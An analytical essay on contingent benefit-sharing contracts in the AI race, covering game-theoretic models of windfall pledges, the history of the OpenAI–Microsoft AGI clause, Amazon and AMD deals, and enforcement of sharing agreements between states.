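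Alder and Birch planned to pay each other rather than outside causes. Bova and colleagues don't consider such payments, but their payoffs can be adapted to include them. If the winner pays the loser half the prize, each firm holds 0.5 and values the 0.5 its rival holds at 0.25. Both get 0.75 in total, and the race is fully safe. The 10% in Alder and Birch's actual contract reduces the chance of disaster only from 23% to about 20%.

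*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) also finds that the loser may need nearly half of the value of AGI. In the model, two equal rivals decide when to deploy AGI, and each deploys as soon as leading is better for it than following. A disaster would hurt both equally whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect that choice. Suppose deployment costs 1, a disaster would cost each side 10, and there is an 80% chance that the system is safe. The rivals deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, although they would do best jointly by waiting until it is worth 6.25. Giving the loser 40% of the value makes them wait that long, and the required share approaches half as the possible disaster gets worse.

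Some modelling also supports the idea that the prize makes firms hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs that pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The contest for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if it has a 25% chance. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the risk it imposes on the others. The 75% and 25% chances are illustrative inputs, not estimates, but the contest matters a good deal in both cases.

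### Would the leader want to withdraw?

Bova and colleagues claim that firms rarely want to leave an early clause once they know their positions. They compare two limits on donation enmity. The early limit, 0.42 in the baseline, is the highest enmity at which firms accept a full pledge before they know their capabilities. The late limit is the highest at which a leader that already knows its lead would accept some pledge. It equals 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without a clause, and averages about 0.59 over the draws. Because the late limit is often higher, they conclude that firms that signed early would lose a lot by leaving.

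I don't think the comparison supports that conclusion.

A late limit shows that some pledge would suit the leader, and that pledge can be small. A firm that signed early must keep the pledge it signed. The average also includes leaders that would be fully safe without a clause. They gain nothing from one and would accept only a pledge of zero, but each counts as 0.5. Counting them as 0 lowers the average to about 0.31, below the early limit.

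A more direct test is to take an early clause that both firms would sign and check who would still want it. Take the full pledge with d = 0.4. The leader gets 0.6 under the clause, and without it gets Δ/0.5, or 1 if its lead is at least 0.5. It therefore prefers to leave whenever Δ is above 0.3. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give the probability of such a lead as

((2 − 0.3)/2)² ≈ 0.72.

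In the paper's baseline, the leader would rather be out of the clause in about 72% of draws. Better causes lower that share only a little, to 60% at d = 0.1. It can't fall below 56% while d is above zero, because in 56% of draws the leader would be fully safe without any pledge.

The claim holds up much better in more dangerous races. The table shows the results of the same test in other cases, again with a full pledge and d = 0.4.

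| Race | Early limit on d | Leaders that would rather leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0.42 | 72% |
| 5 firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0.67 | 44% |
| 2 firms, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0.71 | 49% |
| 2 firms, μ = 1, e = 1 | 0.83 | 16% |
| 5 firms, μ = 1, e = 1 | 0.97 | 1% |

Even the leader needs the clause to avoid a disaster when rivals are close together and hate to lose. But if one firm may get well ahead, its early signature is poor evidence that it will still want the deal once it is ahead.

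### What the leader would ask for instead

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a leader will want to weaken a strong early clause even if it prefers the clause to nothing, and they call for models that include renegotiation. Their formulas already show what the leader would ask for. Suppose Alder's lead is 0.25. Without the clause its safety and payoff would be 0.5, so it prefers the full pledge, which gives it 0.6. But it would like a smaller pledge better still. Its favourite is

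(1 − s) / (1 − d × s) = (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.625.

This is the smallest pledge that makes full safety possible. A smaller one would tempt Birch to undercut, and anything larger would have Alder give away more money without making the race safer. Cutting the pledge from 1 to 0.625 raises Alder's payoff from 0.6 to 0.75, lowers Birch's from 0.6 to about 0.56, and leaves the causes with over a third less money.

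| Alder's lead | Payoff without the clause | Largest pledge it would keep | Pledge it would like best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 100% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 75% | 42% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.50 or more | 1 | 0% | 0% |

If renegotiation let the leader always dictate its preferred pledge before the firms chose their safety levels, the race would stay fully safe, but the average pledge would fall from 100% to about 27%.

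The firms could anticipate this by writing a pledge that shrinks as the lead grows, which would keep each payment self-enforcing. But even the largest pledges that leaders would willingly keep average only about 36%, and a firm with a commanding lead would owe nothing. The firms would also have to measure the lead, which raises the same difficulties as dating a capability threshold.

The table's bottom row fits Forethought's warning that it is too late to negotiate once one power has pulled ahead. Bova and colleagues' more hopeful result about late deals applies to close races, where the leader still has to worry about a desperate rival.

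### What happens when the assumptions fail

The clause in the model takes effect only if every firm signs. Suppose Alder made the full pledge alone, with d = 0.4. By the same steps as before, Alder's expected payoff would be about 0.47 and Birch's about 0.70. Alder would do worse than with no clause, and Birch would do better than if both had signed, so without this rule each firm would wait for the other to sign. Gan similarly finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Requiring every firm to sign also lets any firm veto the deal, including a newcomer the others overlooked.

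The model also assumes that the winner pays. Refusing to pay after the race is a more serious problem than wanting to leave during it. Once Alder has won safely, keeping the prize is worth 1 and paying is worth 0.6, however small its lead was, so every winner would prefer to refuse. If firms expect winners to refuse, the pledge no longer makes them more careful, and the safety result fails too.

Partial enforcement can still work. In the model, a full pledge with a 70% chance of payment has the same effect as a certain pledge of 70%. With d = 0.4, firms gain from signing only if they believe the chance of payment is above about 64%. That level seems achievable for a company under an ordinary court, but Kapelko (2026) objects in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that windfall clauses need an outside enforcer, and none exists above states.

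Firms can have reason to hold back even without a contract. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies, in which firms respond to current positions. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are possible, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Like the work of Bova and colleagues, this implies that danger makes cooperation easier. But the model doesn't include payments, so it can explain why a leader would slow down, but not why it would share its earnings.

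In Bova and colleagues' model, the trigger is certain and costs nothing to check. A missed trigger would have the same effect as a failure to pay, whereas a low chance of any windfall doesn't matter because it scales down the benefits and the costs together. Firms gain so little in the baseline that checking costs could also make the pledge not worth signing. With d = 0.4, firms would do slightly better without the clause if auditors and administrators used up 4% of the donated money. Nobody has to inspect how careful the firms are, though, because the pledge changes what they want to do.

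That advantage disappears if the parties promise restraint directly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country that pause AI development and pay to monitor each other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret breakout takes less and less time. In Gan's example, the deal can hold for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling the cost means the deal never holds. A deal that both sides like at signing can therefore fail later even if neither has moved ahead.

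Hidden progress is a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model too, because it lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. Transparency therefore helps sustain restraint in that model, but it raises the risk in the Armstrong race. The results probably differ because firms in the Armstrong race choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to a rival's later moves.

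Bova and colleagues also give the winner and the losers the same donation enmity, which is reasonable only if the winner doesn't choose the causes. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks argues that the pledged money would mainly benefit the firm's managers and give them a reason to hurry. Suppose the winner's managers value the donations at 0.9 because they pick the causes, and the losers value them at 0.6. Even a full pledge then leaves an effective enmity of a third and a disaster risk of about 16%. This is a good reason to settle the causes and who distributes the money before anyone signs.

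### When the rivals start unequal

The early clause treats the firms as equals because nobody knows anyone's capability, but real firms usually have some idea who is ahead when they sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a likely winner may refuse to join an agreement between states, though even a side with an 80% chance of winning might join if it feared disaster enough.

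A weaker rival may also behave differently from the follower in the Armstrong race, which gives up once it is far enough behind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe cases where the frontrunner would rather pause but the laggard races on, because it sees a small chance of overtaking. They find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and a sharing contract would reduce that advantage. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, by contrast, weak or only moderately hostile laggards don't use a risky technology unless they catch up with the leader.

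*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence from people as well. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead chose it less. This result needs repeating because it came from an exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support the comparison the researchers had registered in advance. If real laggards gamble more as they fall behind, a large lead would protect Alder less than the Armstrong race implies, and some of the 72% of leaders that would rather leave the clause would have a reason to stay.

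## What happened to the milestone clauses in AI companies' contracts

The race model leaves open whether a real company that signs early will still want the deal once its position has improved. The best-known case is the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in 2019, when OpenAI was a small laboratory. It made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies changed the terms in 2023, October 2025 and April 2026, and after the last change the payments no longer depended on AGI.

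### The clause in 2019

OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product business. In July 2019, it announced that it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under the deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

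The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page document defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses almost the same wording but has "systems" in the plural. A collection of specialised models, each better than people at one job, might therefore meet the charter's definition, but Microsoft could have argued that it didn't meet the contract's because no single system outperformed humans at most of that work.

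Only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Court documents that GeekWire examined suggest why Microsoft accepted this. In early 2018, Microsoft's head of AI research recalled visiting OpenAI and seeing no immediate breakthrough towards AGI. In July 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also had some protection, because it had supplied 85% of the limited partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure.

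### A profit test in 2023

The 2023 agreement added a test known as "sufficient AGI". Willison, citing press reports, writes that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This test made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI hastily, because the company would first need a system that could pay off its early investors. But the test concerned what the systems could earn, which an auditor cannot determine from the accounts. A dispute about whether OpenAI had built AGI would therefore have been about a business forecast. For example, a system that makes $5 billion a year could earn $100 billion in twenty years if rivals never caught up, but much less if they caught up in three.

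Microsoft also used a far simpler milestone, revenue, which everyone involved could count. According to GeekWire, Altman told OpenAI's staff in 2022 that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see $100 million in revenue before making their next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI responded within months by enlarging its sales operation. Microsoft made the $10 billion investment in January 2023.

### The expert panel of October 2025

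By 2025, OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company, and it needed Microsoft's approval. An investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year, and this deadline gave Microsoft leverage. The AGI clause was a major sticking point in the talks, according to The Decoder.

Under the deal announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) also listed which of Microsoft's rights still depended on AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms for most of those rights.

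| Microsoft's right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence, and OpenAI's programming interface only on Azure | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No new terms announced |

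The October deal had already removed the greatest danger to Microsoft, that a declaration of AGI would cut it off from OpenAI's models. The deal also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, its models had to stay below limits on computing power. The companies set those limits well above what developers were then using to train leading models.

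Several details of the panel stayed private. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would apply. On 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged, but they dropped the arrangement 59 days later.

### April 2026

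The revenue share now runs through 2030 at the same percentage as before, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and Field (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*.

The companies exchanged an uncertain end date for a fixed one, and a rough calculation shows the effect on Microsoft's revenue share. Transformer puts that share at roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so Microsoft's share would be $8 billion a year at that rate. Suppose both companies had expected the panel to verify AGI at the end of either 2028 or 2032, with equal probability. From the start of 2027, Microsoft would have collected $16 billion in the first case and $48 billion in the second, or $32 billion on average. With a fixed end in 2030, it collects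 $32 billion, as long as the total stays below the cap.

If both companies were averse to risk, both would prefer the fixed date. The usual argument for a contingent contract is that the contingency removes risk, but the AGI clause added it. The clause released OpenAI from payment just when OpenAI was likely to become much richer, and took income from Microsoft just when its partner was becoming more powerful. By contrast, Alder and Birch's payment goes from the company that has just succeeded to the one that hasn't.

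### Why the companies dropped the clause

The most popular explanation for why the companies dropped the clause is that its definition was vague, and the record supports part of this. They began with a sentence from the charter, then added a profit figure and then a panel, which suggests they didn't trust their own definition. But the wording was just as vague in 2019, so vagueness explains why the clause needed revising but not why the companies gave up on it in April 2026.

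OpenAI's power to declare AGI was a serious problem for Microsoft and probably accounts for much of the October 2025 deal. But it is also a weak explanation for the removal of the clause in April 2026, because by then OpenAI could no longer end the revenue share by itself.

The stakes were rising. A 20% share of OpenAI's revenue would have been worth $2.6 billion a year at the 2025 level of $13 billion, and about three times as much at the 2026 rate. AGI also seemed nearer. Under the October 2025 terms, the panel might have had to rule on OpenAI's declaration of the AGI era in September 2026, with billions of dollars depending on the ruling. The companies could not have known this in April, but they could see that a declaration was becoming more likely.

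The timing best fits the explanation that the companies weakened the AGI clause while pursuing an unrelated aim, cloud sales. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to a large investment and cloud deal with Amazon, Microsoft's main cloud competitor. Microsoft considered legal action because the deal might breach its own contract, according to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting. In the April agreement, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights and OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud company. This removed much of what the clause controlled, because the companies no longer needed to decide whether AGI had ended those rights.

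OpenAI's wish to sell shares to the public probably helped as well. The October restructuring opened the way to a listing, and Altman thought the company would probably need one to raise enough money. Investors would have found it hard to value a company whose largest partner might lose its revenue share on a date that depended on a panel's view of AGI. This is an inference, though OpenAI listed certainty and greater predictability among its reasons for the April changes.

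The cloud dispute probably led the companies to renegotiate, and neither had much reason to keep the clause because its trigger was vague and increasingly expensive. Under the new terms, Microsoft no longer had to worry that its income would end early and stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, while OpenAI got the cap and the freedom to use other clouds.

### How much one clause can show

The history is good evidence that two companies can come to regard a capability trigger as more trouble than it is worth. Both knew far more about OpenAI's models than any outsider and could afford excellent lawyers, but they still preferred a date to a capability trigger.

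OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is weak evidence that such triggers fail when someone uses them. OpenAI never invoked the clause, no panel ruled on a declaration, and no court had to interpret the definition. The companies rewrote the terms before the milestone was reached, so we can't tell from this case whether a winner would refuse to pay afterwards. OpenAI had become much stronger since 2019, but it still needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and Microsoft used that need to get better terms.

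The clause also differs from Alder and Birch's contract because reaching AGI freed OpenAI from obligations to an investor, rather than requiring a winner to compensate a loser. This was partly so that a non-profit could direct the technology towards the benefit of humanity. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, whereas Alder would want to avoid passing the test. The case therefore offers little guidance on concealment, the main danger in Alder and Birch's contract.

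### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

Amazon agreed on 27 February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but only $15 billion was due at once. According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy them if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. The published copy blacks out the definition of that event.

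Two days earlier, The Information had reported that the $35 billion would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing, with the terms still under negotiation (The Manila Times, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, 2026). Altman seemed to contradict this on the day of the announcement, when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the undisclosed milestone was not AGI.

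Taken literally, though, Altman's remark doesn't rule out an AGI trigger. He was talking about deals that stop at AGI, as Microsoft's rights did, whereas Amazon's payment would have started at the milestone. The negotiators may also have changed the terms after the leak. It's unclear from the public evidence what the milestone was.

The rest of the letter is easier to assess, and parts of it would suit Alder and Birch. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the funding event, and Amazon then had five business days to pay. Late notice would delay the payment by the same number of days but not cancel it. The Delaware Court of Chancery could order either company to perform, and ordinary money damages could not exceed the unpaid part of the $35 billion. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies' collaboration agreement ended.

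Pairing an unclear milestone with an unmistakable one can reduce the amount of money at stake in a dispute. Suppose OpenAI claimed to have reached the unclear milestone in early 2027, Amazon disagreed, and OpenAI listed its shares a year later. Amazon would have to pay either way, so the companies would be arguing only about a year's delay, worth about $1.75 billion at 5% interest. Without the listing trigger, they would be arguing about all $35 billion. This protection disappears if OpenAI stays private past the end of 2028.

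Amazon paid early, so the milestone conditions were never tested. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not say why it had paid. According to 金融界, OpenAI had reached neither milestone, and people familiar with the matter linked Amazon's decision to the April agreement with Microsoft.

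Amazon had little to gain on price by paying early, since it would have received shares at the same effective price after a listing. It may have cared more about its cloud business. OpenAI had promised to expand its spending with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years, so some of the investment should return as sales. Amazon had originally said it expected to pay within months "when certain conditions are met", and it did pay within months, though apparently without the conditions being met. The episode shows that a payer will sometimes waive a milestone when paying suits its other interests, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the milestone would have worked.

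### From capped returns to a warrant

OpenAI's for-profit arm began in 2019 with an output trigger that capped investors' profits and would send anything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled the company. According to Transformer, the cap was 100 times the original stake, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

In some ways this was a bolder promise than the Windfall Clause, whose top illustrative rate is 50%. But in an email that GeekWire quotes, Hood pointed out that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and called it neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". OpenAI later loosened the cap, reportedly by letting it rise 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would have grown about sixfold in ten years. The October 2025 restructuring then abolished it.

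The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, in place of the profits above the cap. This stake gives it more than the old rule would have if OpenAI does moderately well, and less if OpenAI does extremely well. Suppose, for illustration, that the investors' caps had totaled $1 trillion. If OpenAI ended up worth $800 billion, the old rule would have given the non-profit nothing, while 26% is worth $208 billion. At $5 trillion, the old rule would have given it $4 trillion and the new stake $1.3 trillion. The two amounts are equal when OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion.

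Whether that exchange was fair depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are. According to Transformer, Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the non-profit with more than half the company, because the non-profit was selling its claim on a future in which AGI goes well. The boards of the Foundation and the new company were also almost identical, so the Foundation had no fully separate negotiator. Such overlap can make a contract that benefits the public easy to reopen, because the people who hold the public's claim also run the company that owes it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did, however, spend nearly a year in talks with OpenAI.

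The Foundation kept some claim on the gains from extreme success through its warrant. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the amount grows the further the price exceeds that threshold. A share price just above the threshold should therefore bring only a small payment. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, the warrant would only start to pay at a company value of $5 trillion, ten times the value in October 2025. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't tell whether it replaces much of what the Foundation gave up.

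If the company issues many more shares, its total value could rise tenfold without its share price doing so. The warrant's value to the Foundation also depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation could get nothing from it if a boom ended in the fourteenth year.

A share price is also open to dispute when the shares don't trade on a public market. During the 2025 negotiations, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The final deal implied a valuation of $500 billion. If OpenAI were still private in 2040, its owners could disagree about whether the price had risen tenfold almost as easily as Microsoft and OpenAI could have disagreed about whether AGI had been reached.

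### AMD's warrants

Chip companies have also begun to share gains with the AI developers that buy from them. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The first part vests, meaning OpenAI becomes entitled to buy those shares, after AMD delivers enough of a new chip to use one gigawatt of power. According to AMD, the warrant vests in full only if purchases reach six gigawatts and AMD's share price meets a series of targets rising to $600.

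At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million to exercise it. AMD could meet this obligation even if it had spent all its money on growth, because it would pay in new shares. It would owe the last of them only if its own value had risen enormously. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost, since each would own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

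AMD's warrant to OpenAI works partly as a discount for a very large customer, and the two companies agree in the *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) to treat it as one for tax purposes. It also gives OpenAI a share in the gains that its own orders help create. OpenAI says the purpose is "to further align strategic interests".

The warrant expires on 5 October 2030, and AMD then cancels any unvested shares. If OpenAI had bought all six gigawatts but AMD's shares had never risen above $590, OpenAI would lose the last part of the warrant. Holders of Celgene's contingent value rights lost their money to the same kind of all-or-nothing deadline. AMD would find it harder to cause such a miss deliberately, because a company can rarely hold down its share price without hurting its own shareholders and managers.

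Delivery records and stock-exchange prices show whether the two main conditions are met. AMD's shares trade on Nasdaq, but if they stopped trading, an independent appraiser agreed on by both companies would set their value when the warrant was exercised. OpenAI can collect only if further "technical and commercial" conditions are also met, but the published copy omits these and the vesting schedule. The structure seems to have suited AMD, which gave Meta a nearly identical warrant in February 2026, according to the filing Boardroom Alpha reproduces.

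### Prices, dates and hardware

| Contract | Trigger | Who decides | Expiry | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI clause, 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | None known | Amended in 2023 |
| AGI clause, 2023 | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI's board | None known | Amended in October 2025 |
| AGI clause, October 2025 | AGI | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies | 2030 for research access, none announced for the revenue share | Replaced for the revenue share in April 2026 |
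| Microsoft's revenue share, April 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | The accounts | 2030, with a total cap | Payments continue |
| Amazon's $35 billion | Undisclosed milestone or a US listing | OpenAI gives notice and a Delaware court settles disputes | 31 December 2028 | Amazon paid early, by July 2026 |
| Cap on investors' returns | Profits above a multiple of the stake | The accounts | None known | Loosened, then abolished in October 2025 |
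| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | Share price up more than tenfold | The share price | About October 2040 | Still to be decided |
| AMD's warrant to OpenAI | Gigawatts bought, AMD's share price and undisclosed conditions | Delivery records and the stock exchange for the two main conditions | 5 October 2030 | AMD gave Meta a similar one |

The terms that AI companies have published have shifted away from capability milestones. Since October 2025, the companies have tied money to a calendar date, a share price, a stock market listing or a quantity of chips, and the only published capability trigger for a payment lasted six months. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's October restructuring also lifted long-standing restrictions on its ability to raise capital. A company that wants to attract many investors has good reason to offer terms that all of them can check.

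The table's eight rows are limited evidence. OpenAI is a party to every contract, so the pattern may reflect one company's experience with one awkward clause. Companies also redact the terms they consider most sensitive, which probably include capability milestones. Amazon's funding event may have been a capability milestone, and AMD's technical conditions may include others.

AI companies still use contingent contracts, even though they prefer prices and hardware. Microsoft and OpenAI removed the capability trigger from their contract but kept the output trigger, so the amount Microsoft receives still depends on how well OpenAI does. The payments now rise with OpenAI's revenue up to a cap and stop at an end date. This schedule is close to those most likely to stay within the self-enforcing range.

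However, the simpler triggers do less of what Alder and Birch wanted. A fixed date does not protect against losing the race. A warrant on the winner's shares would protect the loser, but all the warrants in these contracts went to a controlling non-profit or a large customer. None of the contracts requires a leading AI developer to pay a rival that fell behind.

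## Contingent sharing terms between states

A state that is owed money under a sharing agreement has much weaker options than a private party, which can sue. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and enforcement falls to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. A great power will therefore pay no more than it would lose by refusing, through reduced trade, retaliation and forfeited deposits.

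### What one state could give another

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts what states could share into three categories: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. A leading state could also promise to limit how it uses its own AI.

Money is the most flexible of these, because the recipient can spend it on anything. It is also the easiest to stop paying. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded that level in 2023. A rival can also spend the money on its army, so voters may object even when their country can afford the payment.

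Computing power is harder to take back once the chips are in the recipient's country, but the recipient could use them to train a competing model. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling in which sharing AI technology narrows the gap between two states and draws the weaker one into a race it would otherwise have avoided. A cash payment has less of this effect because it mainly makes losing less painful.

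When a country uses a foreign model over the internet, the provider can cut off access at any time. A country that had rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around such a model would be easy to threaten. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access, so they would gain little directly from a model shared this way.

A losing state may most want a promise to limit the use of AI, even though such a promise transfers nothing. A government that fears an attack on its nuclear forces would probably give up a lot of money for a believable promise not to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state with dominant AI could make such promises credible. It leaves open how to keep the demands on that state reasonable, for example by limiting them to respect for other countries' sovereignty. It also suggests that several countries together may have stronger ways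 to bind themselves than one country does.

### MacAskill's convention

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a procedure for the start of an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI speeds up technological progress about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Governments would define the starting point in advance, and a panel of leading experts would decide whether the world had reached it, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines.

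The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month after the panel's decision and to hold an international convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they also verifiably paused and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing the files that make up a trained model. The delegates would draft treaties on questions that existing law barely covers, including who may claim newly valuable resources in space and how people will keep economic power once machines do most of the work.

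MacAskill wants the threshold to come early enough that no country is yet far more powerful than the rest, so that a threat to withhold essential equipment is still effective. He also wants it late enough that politicians can see the change coming and can use AI to help them think about it.

The proposal sets the trigger and the procedure in advance, but not a payment schedule. A convention would decide the shares, and MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still control its decisions. His main protection against lopsided terms is to hold the talks before the leading state gets too far ahead.

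MacAskill argues that a country might agree to pause despite its lead, because a pause would make rivals less likely to steal models, interrupt supplies or attack first. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about a change that could unseat them, and to care about more than national advantage. The first reason seems the strongest, because a month's pause would reduce the lead fairly little. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a rival that ignored the pause would gain about 21% on that measure in a month. A country that was six months ahead would still be ahead. MacAskill thinks the leader will probably be more than a month ahead, but concedes that the plan might fail if it isn't.

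A month is also very little time to write treaties. The conference that finished the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, starting from a draft the great powers had already prepared. MacAskill expects governments to do much of the work beforehand too, and notes that the delegates could extend the pause.

The trigger may also come too late. If AI advanced from the threshold to overwhelming power in a few weeks, the contest would be over before the delegates met. MacAskill considers such a fast change very unlikely and expects it to take months or a few years. He adds that states could agree in advance to start the pause as soon as AI crosses the threshold. The pause would then not have to wait for the convention to assemble, but the panel would still have to notice the crossing, and METR's review of Anthropic's models took long enough for time horizons to double. Giving the panel a deadline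 and letting it act on incomplete evidence would be safer, since a false alarm would waste only a month.

One commenter on the proposal worried that, because most world leaders don't expect an intelligence explosion, some might make generous concessions they think they will never have to honour. This would make early signatures easier to get but less reliable.

### Enforcement without a court

MacAskill suggests that the convention could enforce its treaties by, for example, requiring further AI development to go through an international collaboration. Forethought explains in more detail how two great powers could hold each other to a division of future resources.

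The most conventional method is balanced growth, in which each power retaliates if the other takes more than its share. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 10 a year to each power, and secretly breaking it is worth 30 a year until the other power notices and 4 a year after that. Suppose also that each power values each year at 90% of the year before.

| Years before the other side notices | Gain from cheating | Later loss |
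| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 54 |
| 2 | 38 | 49 |
| 3 | 54 | 44 |

A state gains by cheating if the other side takes three years to notice, but not if it notices within two. Each power therefore needs a fairly current picture of the other's computing power, AI systems and weapons. Forethought worries that a state could build up the decisive technologies in secret. If one breach is enough to win, the calculation fails, because the cheating state no longer fears retaliation and its payoff doesn't drop to 4 a year.

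*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that agreements based only on verification could become unstable if states thought their rivals might suddenly break out of them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty suggests a partial remedy. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Two AI powers could similarly leave each other a way to disable their AI projects, so that neither could safely break the agreement after gaining a small lead. They would have to accept the risk that someone disables a project by mistake.

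Staged terms require less of the parties. A first agreement might cover only the resources that either side could use in the next twenty years and commit both sides to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. The powers would only need to observe who was using a fairly short list of resources. This suits governments that don't yet trust their own judgement or the AI advice they receive. But like any promise to negotiate later, staged terms encourage each side to race for a stronger position before the talks.

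Each power could also hand part of its decision-making to an AI system that carries out the deal even when its owner does not want to. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack after the leadership had died, except that the AI would scale its response to the size of the breach. In another version, the AI controls systems that would damage its own country if that country broke the deal.

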